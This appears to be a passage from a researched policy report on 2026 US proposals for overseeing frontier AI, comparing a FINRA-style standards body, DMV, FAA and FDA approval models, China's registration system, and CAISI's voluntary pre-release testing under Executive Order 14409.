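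He also worries that the industry would write one set of acceptable rules and then stop. The supervisor he proposes could therefore ask for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. The companies would have a reason to act, since most would rather draft a rule themselves than have an agency do it.

Thomas's proposal for enforcement is closer than Hassabis's to what FINRA does. His inspectors would look at how a company chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release, and his tests would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Covering internal models is important because the break-in at Hugging Face took place during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a review in the last month before release might have come too late to prevent it. Thomas also suggests that the body could require employees who sign off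 on safety tests to hold a personal licence from it. A safety officer under pressure to approve a model would then have a licence to lose, as a broker does.

Thomas disagrees with Hassabis about who should sit on the board. Technical staff would write and run the tests, so he thinks governors need judgement, political skill and a willingness to challenge companies more than they need a Turing Award. An independent candidate would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should produce people whom both groups respect, but it would also let the industry governors block a candidate they thought too strict.

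Google's paper and the Bessent plan are less developed, at least in published accounts. Google, like Hassabis, wants the rules to cover foreign models. According to Thomas, it favours eventually having each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Bessent's regulator would be independent and report to the SEC. In July, Thomas wrote that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal.

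### The companies' talks and the position in December 2026

Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites people who told CNN that Hassabis's essay prompted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss a standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two companies, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

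The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. Zuckerberg also reportedly phoned Trump to advise against the idea. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that there was "no consensus" among the companies on what the standards should be.

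According to 李, the planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether the body should also test models itself. The government's CAISI already does some of this testing, though some in the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the testing frontier models need.

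The people under discussion for leading roles included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and David Friedberg, an investor who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, was among the possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the kind of credibility the companies wanted than of who would provide it.

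Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped to have his proposed standards body working before the end of the year. By early December, Congress had passed no law to create one, the White House had not adopted the Bessent plan, and there was no confirmed launch of the companies' own version. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, sums up the eleven weeks since Amodei's September call for oversight as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

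The administration had focused on the voluntary White House accord. CNA reports that the signatories have since promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company would still set its own standards, whereas FINRA applies one set of rules to all its members.

A federal plan could still be revived. The president's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group on AI policy, has 120 days from 4 October to report, or until the beginning of February 2027. Its leader, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and his group is considering compulsory incident reports from developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The power to require these reports would be useful to any regulator, but it would not require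 developers to have their models reviewed before release.

Some proposals had also gone beyond self-regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation. They include independent safety tests and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) still list a FINRA-style body among the ideas in circulation in December, but they prefer a new expert agency that would also enforce rules on competition and data.

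### Paying one's own examiner

Industry funding is the most obvious weakness of all these designs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites the credit-rating business as the closest cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that was too strict risked losing the work to a competitor, and many top-rated securities turned out to be of very poor quality.

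A single compulsory examiner removes part of that problem. A developer that received a bad result could not pay a more lenient examiner instead, just as a brokerage cannot leave FINRA for a more lenient regulator. This is a good argument for compulsory membership, and a difficulty for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants several competing evaluation bodies, each answering to a different federal agency. Competition might improve the tests, but Cato warns that developers could look for the easiest examiner, and it wants a common federal minimum to limit this.

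Even a single examiner could come to depend on the companies it examines. FINRA has thousands of members and can risk displeasing most of them. A frontier body might have only five or ten, and if each paid it directly, losing or waiting for one contribution could damage its budget. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year, not including computing.

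Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would then have much influence over the budget, and a law would set upper and lower limits on the charge. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, allowing industry money to pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. That separation seems sensible, because a slightly weaker definition could be worth far more to a developer than any saving on fees. But someone else would have to pay for the definitions every year, and Thomas prefers industry money partly because he considers funding from Congress unstable.

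FINRA's other protection is that public governors hold a majority on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which those governors' interests change and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. A former executive can meet a formal test of independence and still think like people in the industry. In AI, few people are suitable, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or may hope to.

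Thomas points out some pressure in the opposite direction. Members want inspectors to look hard at their rivals, and each rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer will usually want any given rule enforced. This pressure would help least with a rule that all members found expensive, and it would not help companies that aren't members. Aidan Gomez of Cohere thinks the real dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

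The conflict of interest is most serious in the companies' own plan. FINRA's members pay for it, but the SEC can rewrite its rules and overturn its decisions. The planned Standards Authority would have no such supervisor. The Authority might still improve on current practice. Safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by developers or by outside firms they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A common standard for auditors would at least make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient auditor.

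### FINRA's record

FINRA has missed very large frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a network that included a FINRA member firm. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had given warnings between 2003 and 2005. The staff did not follow up on them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities they could regulate. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business mostly outside FINRA's authority.

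The SEC, a government agency with wider powers, also failed to stop both men for years despite repeated warnings, so these cases are weak evidence that a public agency would do better. They provide stronger evidence that gaps in a regulator's authority are dangerous. A body that could examine only finished frontier models might similarly miss trouble that began with an internal model, or with a derivative that fell just below its benchmarks.

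Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), used FINRA's public database to study misconduct among American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year.

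Critics can reasonably say that FINRA leaves too many repeat offenders in business. Its defenders can answer that the researchers could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes the records, and that nobody knows how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. The comparison with AI is loose in any case. When an adviser cheats a customer, FINRA can order the firm to repay the money, bar the adviser, and learn from thousands of such cases. That approach works much less well for an AI harm that might happen once and be impossible to repair.

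### The supervisor's expertise

The Bessent plan would put the new body under the SEC. Thomas accepts that the SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising private regulators, but says it lacks the technical knowledge to judge tests for cyber or biological threats and the security clearances to handle the results. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that FINRA's inspections have never produced findings that were themselves sensitive for national security. A test of a frontier model, however, might show exactly how to attack a power grid. The body would also have early access to every major developer's models, making it one of the most attractive targets for foreign spies.

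The SEC could do much of a supervisor's ordinary work without running the tests itself. It could check that the body had consulted properly, applied its rules equally and given developers a fair hearing, while CAISI or the national laboratories judged the science. But the most important disputes would probably be technical. If a developer appealed because a test exaggerated what its model could do, the SEC would need its own experts or have to trust someone else's.

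Thomas would instead build the supervisor from CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, though he concedes that the department leans towards industry. The department also used export controls to shut down Fable 5, so developers may not find the choice reassuring. Cato's plan would attach the cybersecurity examiner to the federal cybersecurity agency and the biological examiner to the health department, with CAISI setting common thresholds. Each supervisor would then have expertise in its subject, but the developer of a general-purpose model might have to satisfy all of them.

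### What the body would enforce

FINRA inherited a large body of law. Congress passed the main securities acts in 1933 and 1934, and did not provide for national associations of brokers like FINRA's predecessor until 1938. An inspector examining a firm's books today can use those acts, decades of SEC rules and many court decisions to judge whether the firm has done something wrong. An AI inspector would have very little of this. If a model completed a third of the steps in a simulated cyberattack, the inspector would have no federal standard for judging whether that was too many.

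The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and no set of industry standards for turning a test result into a change in how a company releases its model. A new body could find a model worrying and have no agreed way to respond.

Supporters can reply that the body would be created to write the missing rules, and that people who build models can probably write them faster than Congress. The brokers' regulators also had to define some vague duties, such as observing "just and equitable principles of trade", but they did so largely case by case, after a broker had behaved badly. A body that has to decide before a model is released needs at least a rough standard from the start. Congress would have to say which harms the body was meant to prevent, even if the staff chose the tests.

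### How private self-regulation remains

FINRA is only partly self-regulatory today. According to Cato, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to take the lead in the 1930s, with the government ready to step in. In 1975, after failures by the private regulators, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions. Brokers still fund FINRA and hold 10 of its board seats, but they cannot decide on their own how to regulate themselves.

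Cato expects the same thing in AI, because a body that can keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market will attract demands for close government control. The courts may require it too. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which litigates for free-market causes, argues that even FINRA's present arrangement is unconstitutional. More supervision would make the body more accountable, but it would also bring back some of the approvals, appeals and delays that a private regulator was supposed to avoid. To limit them, Cato suggests that Congress set firm deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model, with temporary safeguards, while an appeal is pending.

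Sacks has the opposite concern, that the companies would have too much influence. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established companies, because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said it could not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making. He was criticizing a statutory regime, but a compulsory standards body could impose the same kind of cost.

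Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers much of this complaint, because a start-up with a modest model would have no obligations to the body. Thomas argues that for a company that trains at the frontier, the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of computing. The exemption works less well for a small company that adapts somebody else's frontier open-weight model, because that company could face the same test as Google.

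## Government approval before release: the DMV, FAA and FDA comparisons

### Sacks's argument

Sacks aimed his written post about "a DMV for AI" at Amodei, but in spoken remarks in August he also applied the phrase to the FINRA idea. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the "self" in "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" for an agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted that models would get "lined up in a queue waiting to get their test done", and that this would slow American developers down "horribly".

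He also argued that approval would protect the leading companies from competition. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of the 21 August episode of *All-In*, reports his view that FINRA mainly protects big banks from start-ups. In the same episode he predicted that regulators would ban open models by holding them to standards they cannot meet.

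Sacks says China would not impose the same constraints on itself, so any delay in America would help Chinese developers catch up. He pointed out that the FAA and the FDA take years to approve new products. In June, he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

### What a motor-vehicle department approves

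Most of a DMV's work concerns individual drivers and cars. A new driver takes an eye test and a written test, then drives for a few minutes with an examiner. The department also records who owns each car and collects the registration fee. People queue because a clerk or examiner has to deal with each of them.

The DMV does not decide whether Ford can sell a new model. In the United States, a car maker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, later buys some cars to test and can order a recall. The European Union, by contrast, requires government approval for each new type of car. American cars reach the market under a system much like the one Sacks prefers for AI, though his comparison does work as a complaint about slow offices.

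Self-driving cars in California are the exception. The state's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. A company applying for deployment must describe where and in what conditions its cars can drive themselves, carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, and certify that its testing shows the cars are safe. The DMV reviews this evidence but doesn't road-test the cars itself. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Google's sister company Waymo received deployment permits in September 2021, after applying earlier that year.

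On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV also said that Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

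The DMV had approved the cars largely on Cruise's own evidence, which had not shown what a car would do with someone trapped beneath it. The power to withdraw permission was more useful because it took effect immediately and covered every driverless car Cruise had in the state. But the department still relied on Cruise for the facts, so an AI agency with the same power would need developers to be required to report incidents fully.

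California still has the three kinds of permit. In 2025 the DMV proposed that companies complete at least 50,000 miles of testing in an ordinary car at one stage before moving to the next. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A staged permit might suit a closed model quite well. The developer could first offer the model to a few hundred vetted customers, then use the results as evidence for a wider release.

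### Aircraft and medicines

Supporters of approval draw comparisons to other agencies. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of models before release, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett spoke of a process "just like an FDA drug". A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an aviation-style agency that could block or reverse a release.

Amodei's plan would require tests for any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise private organisations to do so and inspect their work. Officials could block a model only for those four risks, and he wants protection against political favouritism, though he doesn't say what form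 it would take. By November he also wanted regulators to be able to stop the training or internal use of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The FAA examines the design of an aircraft, then the factory, then each aircraft built there. For a new type of airliner, the manufacturer and the agency agree which standards apply, and the manufacturer proves that it meets them through calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA estimates that this takes five to nine years. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

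The Boeing 737 MAX showed how that can go wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA enough about a new flight-control system, and that the agency had not understood how powerful the system's final version was. An AI agency would have the same difficulty, since developers would usually know far more about their models than the examiners did.

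A company must show in controlled trials that a new drug works for a particular use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Before the first trial in humans, the FDA has 30 days to object, and the company can go ahead if it hears nothing. When the company later applies for approval, the FDA aims to decide within ten months for a standard drug or six for an urgent one, with up to two months more for a new compound. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline. Sacks is therefore right that drugs take years, but the company spends most of that time gathering evidence rather than waiting for the FDA's decision. None of the leading AI proposals would require trials on that scale, and Hassabis would allow the examiner 30 days.

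| Process | What the examiner looks at | Usual time | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | One driver's eyesight, knowledge and driving | A short test, plus the wait for an appointment | The driver must pass |
| New American car | Nothing before sale | None | The maker certifies the car; NHTSA must find a fault to order a recall |
| Self-driving deployment in California | The company's safety evidence | Months for Cruise and Waymo in 2021 | The company must satisfy the DMV |
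| New airliner (FAA) | The design, the factory and each aircraft | Five to nine years | The maker must prove that it meets the standards |
| New drug (FDA) | Trial results for a particular use | Seven to eight years, including trials | The company must prove that the drug works and is safe enough |

The last column matters most when the tests are inconclusive. A drug company with unclear results doesn't get approval. Amodei's essay could support either blocking or releasing an AI model with unclear results. He writes that officials should block a model that fails to meet high standards of safety, which would the prevent release of such a model. But his detailed proposal lets the government act after determining that a model presents unacceptable risks, which could allow the release. Lawmakers would have to choose between these standards, and their choice would probably affect more releases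 than the name of the agency.

Airliner makers and drug companies also learn early what they have to prove. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained in June that American AI developers did not. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime without knowing which standards a developer had to meet. His argument applies to secret or improvised approval, and a statute with published standards would answer much of it, even if the individual test questions stayed secret.

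### How long the queue might be

Whether models would have to wait for review depends on how many developers submit and how many the examiner can test at once. Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 40 models a year, each review takes 30 days, and each test team reviews one model at a time. Keeping up would require an average of about 3.3 reviews at once (40 × 30 ÷ 365), so three teams would be slightly too few.

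| Test teams | Reviews they can finish in a year | What happens to 40 submissions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three | About 36 | The backlog grows by three or four models a year; after two years a new arrival waits about 70 days for its review to start |
| Four | About 49 | No permanent backlog, but an average wait of about two weeks if models arrive at random |
| Five | About 61 | An average wait of about three days |

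With three teams, the examiner's capacity falls short of demand by less than 10%, yet after two years a 30-day review takes 100 days from submission to result. Sacks's fear is reasonable for an agency with a tight budget. Adding a fifth team would cut the average wait from two weeks to three days, but that team would have spare time in most months, and a finance ministry might well see it as waste.

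Model releases tend to cluster. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Four submissions that close together could occupy four teams for a month while everybody else waited. The figure of 40 also depends on what counts as a new model. It would be far higher if every small update needed a fresh review, and could be much lower if the rule covered only major releases from a handful of developers.

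The FDA has reduced a queue of this kind. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The typical time to approve a new drug fell from around two years to around one. But the deadlines may have made approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff challenged the data.

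Amodei expects AI to produce so many new drug candidates that they will "jam or overload" the current system. An examiner of AI models could face the same pressure if AI also speeds up the development of new models.

Another way to prevent a queue is to let a developer release its model if the examiner runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposal with this feature, in which CAISI must test each model but cannot block it. The strength of the requirement then depends on CAISI's capacity. In the three-team example, the backlog would disappear because some models would go on sale before their tests were finished. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related doubt about Amodei's plan. He says that the major developers already test their models before release, and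 that the hard part is making sure a bad result has consequences.

Even a review that finishes on time costs a developer money. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index, on which a model has typically held the top place for roughly seven weeks. Thirty days is about three-fifths of that, so a developer that had to wait while its rivals did not could lose most of its time in the lead. If every rival had the same wait, each model would reach the top a month later and stay there about as long as before.

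In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If testing delayed every model by a month, that money would arrive a month late, but the period would not be much shorter. If some models were delayed longer than others, their developers would lose more of that period, so the examiner's rule for choosing which model to test next could be worth a great deal of money. Testing models strictly in order of arrival would be harder to manipulate than letting officials decide which were urgent.

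### China's approval system

China already approves AI services before the public can use them, although Sacks's claim that it will not adopt the same constraints is true of the specific tests Amodei and Hassabis want. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes that the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Officials had meant registration to be a light requirement after deployment, but it became a licence when they began withholding it until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics.

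Developers do much of the testing themselves. Under China's 2024 technical guidance, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the second bank. Much of the testing concerns political content and discrimination, and little of it resembles testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack. China's internet regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024. That is about six times the number in the queue example, but checking answers to set questions takes far less work than searching for unknown dangerous abilities.

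The system can still delay a product. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the American frontier. They might have moved faster without the approval requirement, but their progress is evidence against the idea that a country with such a requirement must fall badly behind. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that too much American regulation is the reason.

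Loesel treats the Chinese example mainly as a warning about power. He argues that if a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, a condition about cyber weapons can turn into a condition about opinions that officials dislike. Amodei's limit of four risks is meant to prevent this, and an American developer could go to court, a much stronger protection than a Chinese company has. But a determined official could interpret "cybersecurity" broadly. Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it.

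China's rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so developers are much freer to publish weights for use abroad. In July, Sacks used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to argue that requiring government approval in the US would give Chinese developers an opening. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) adds that US regulators cannot directly control such a release. An American test would do less good than its supporters hope if a criminal could download an equally capable Chinese model the same day. It would still do some good whenever the American model was clearly ahead, and Sacks himself estimates that American models lead by six months or more.

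A 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of a lead of six to nine months. This is a real loss, but it need not grow with each new model, because the developer can train the next one while the examiner tests the last. A lengthening queue would use up more of the lead, and so would a rule that slowed development itself. In November Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, with an exception for safety work. That wait could recur with every generation, so Sacks's argument about China is stronger against it than against a test before release.

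Anthropic has already accepted a delay longer than Hassabis's review. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. He and Sacks roughly agree on the size of that lead, but Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

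### Whether approval would keep out new companies

The fixed costs that Sacks warns about can be heavy for a start-up. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance. Compliance ended up costing more than $344,000 per project, over twice what the company spent on research and development, and PerceptIn later closed. The article doesn't establish that compliance costs alone caused the closure. It mainly criticizes conflicting state laws, and a single federal test might relieve part of that problem, though Amodei would let states add stricter rules.

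Amodei answers by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers. Kahn reports that he told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". A start-up with a modest model might gain customers while its larger rivals waited for approval.

The exemptions are less help to a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that Anthropic's plan covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If any one of these conditions is enough, a start-up with no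 revenue could need a test because of the size of its training run. If a developer had to meet both the training threshold and a financial one, the start-up would be exempt even if its model were dangerous.

Congress could lower the cost of approval without exempting the model from it. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review most new drug applications but can waive the fee for a small company's first one. An AI agency could do the same and help new applicants prepare. Even with a waiver, applicants would pay for lawyers, security and staff to deal with the examiner.

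Kahn argues that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its rules on food safety and labour, and he says regulation is not the main reason for concentration among car makers. He accepts that big chains find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is better off with the rules. His examples show that safety rules and competition can coexist, but they are weaker evidence about approval before release, because a restaurant doesn't need an inspector to approve each new dish and an American car maker certifies its own cars.

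Aircraft and drugs are closer comparisons, and their record is mixed. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Certification makes it harder to compete with them, though the cost of developing an airliner would deter most newcomers anyway. Small biotechnology companies discover many new drugs but often sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the late trials. An AI start-up with a promising frontier model might similarly sell itself to Google if it could not afford the approval process.

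A 30-day test is a much smaller obstacle than years of trials, but a new company that could easily pay for the test might still struggle with the wait. A start-up with a single product has to keep paying its staff and computing bills with nothing to sell, while Google can keep selling its older models and advertising.

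## Voluntary testing in the United States since 2024

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US government already tests frontier models before release, under agreements that developers are free to refuse. CAISI, then known as the US AI Safety Institute, made the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

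CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers learn little about how well a model could write malicious code if it refuses to write any. Testing the modified version also shows roughly what someone could do after stealing the weights, or after downloading them and training the refusals away. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run some tests on classified systems.

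By May CAISI, a small office, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total doesn't show how often developers changed a model because of a result. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that gets a worrying result decides for itself what to do.

CAISI can download and test an open-weight model without an agreement, as it did with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, but only once the weights are available to everyone. To test such a model before release, it needs the developer's cooperation. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, were not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

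### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the White House was by then considering a review of models before release, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

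On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. The table gives the clauses that matter most to developers, taken from the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 3(a) | Officials develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities"; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
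| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered |
| 3(b)(ii) | A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model |
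| 5(a) | Agencies keep all the legal powers they already had |
| 5(c) | Nobody gains a right to enforce the order against the government in court |

Clause 3(a) covers models based only on their ability to attack or defend computers. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, although Hassabis and Amodei both want tests for biological threats.

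Under clause 3(b)(ii), the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave those partners two weeks to find and repair their own weaknesses, the public would wait about six weeks. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government could finish sooner.

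The early access is meant partly to help defenders. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would share the work of finding and patching software flaws. He set no pass mark for models and no procedure for handling a model that alarmed the testers. He did not name CAISI, although the Commerce Department had just made it the industry's main point of contact. The NSA director makes the decision, and the commerce secretary has a consulting role through the head of NIST.

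Both the benchmark and the threshold for a covered model are classified, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer can therefore ask about a particular model without learning the general rule. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them might reveal which attacks it fears most and would let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify secrecy about who conducts a review or how a developer can challenge a mistake.

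### What a developer risks by declining

The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis, suggests that taking part may prove close to compulsory, because a company that stays out could attract national-security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Similarly, a person familiar with the White House discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

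Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open when Trump signed the order. Developers value early customers and the right to choose them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could also be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports.

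### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the detailed framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so the administration chose to keep the framework private.

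OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, and those present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. A month later, companies were still relying largely on memory for its contents, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

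Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not define "state of the art" or "national-security risk". In September, one source summarised the definition for Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI, whose flagship is clearly a frontier model. It is much less helpful to smaller developers with borderline models, many of which were not at the meeting.

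During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the released model, because late changes in training can alter what a model does. But a review that late would probably miss incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

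The framework excludes open-weight models from its definition of a covered model and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. In principle, an American developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights, but few would do so for that reason alone, since they would give up much of the income from selling access. The exclusion still leaves the government without an agreed procedure for an early look at models that nobody can withdraw later.

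Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework is a way for companies to cooperate before release and was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer for an NSA test. This explains only the exclusion of foreign models, because an American company that publishes its weights could cooperate as easily as one that doesn't. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration is more worried about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

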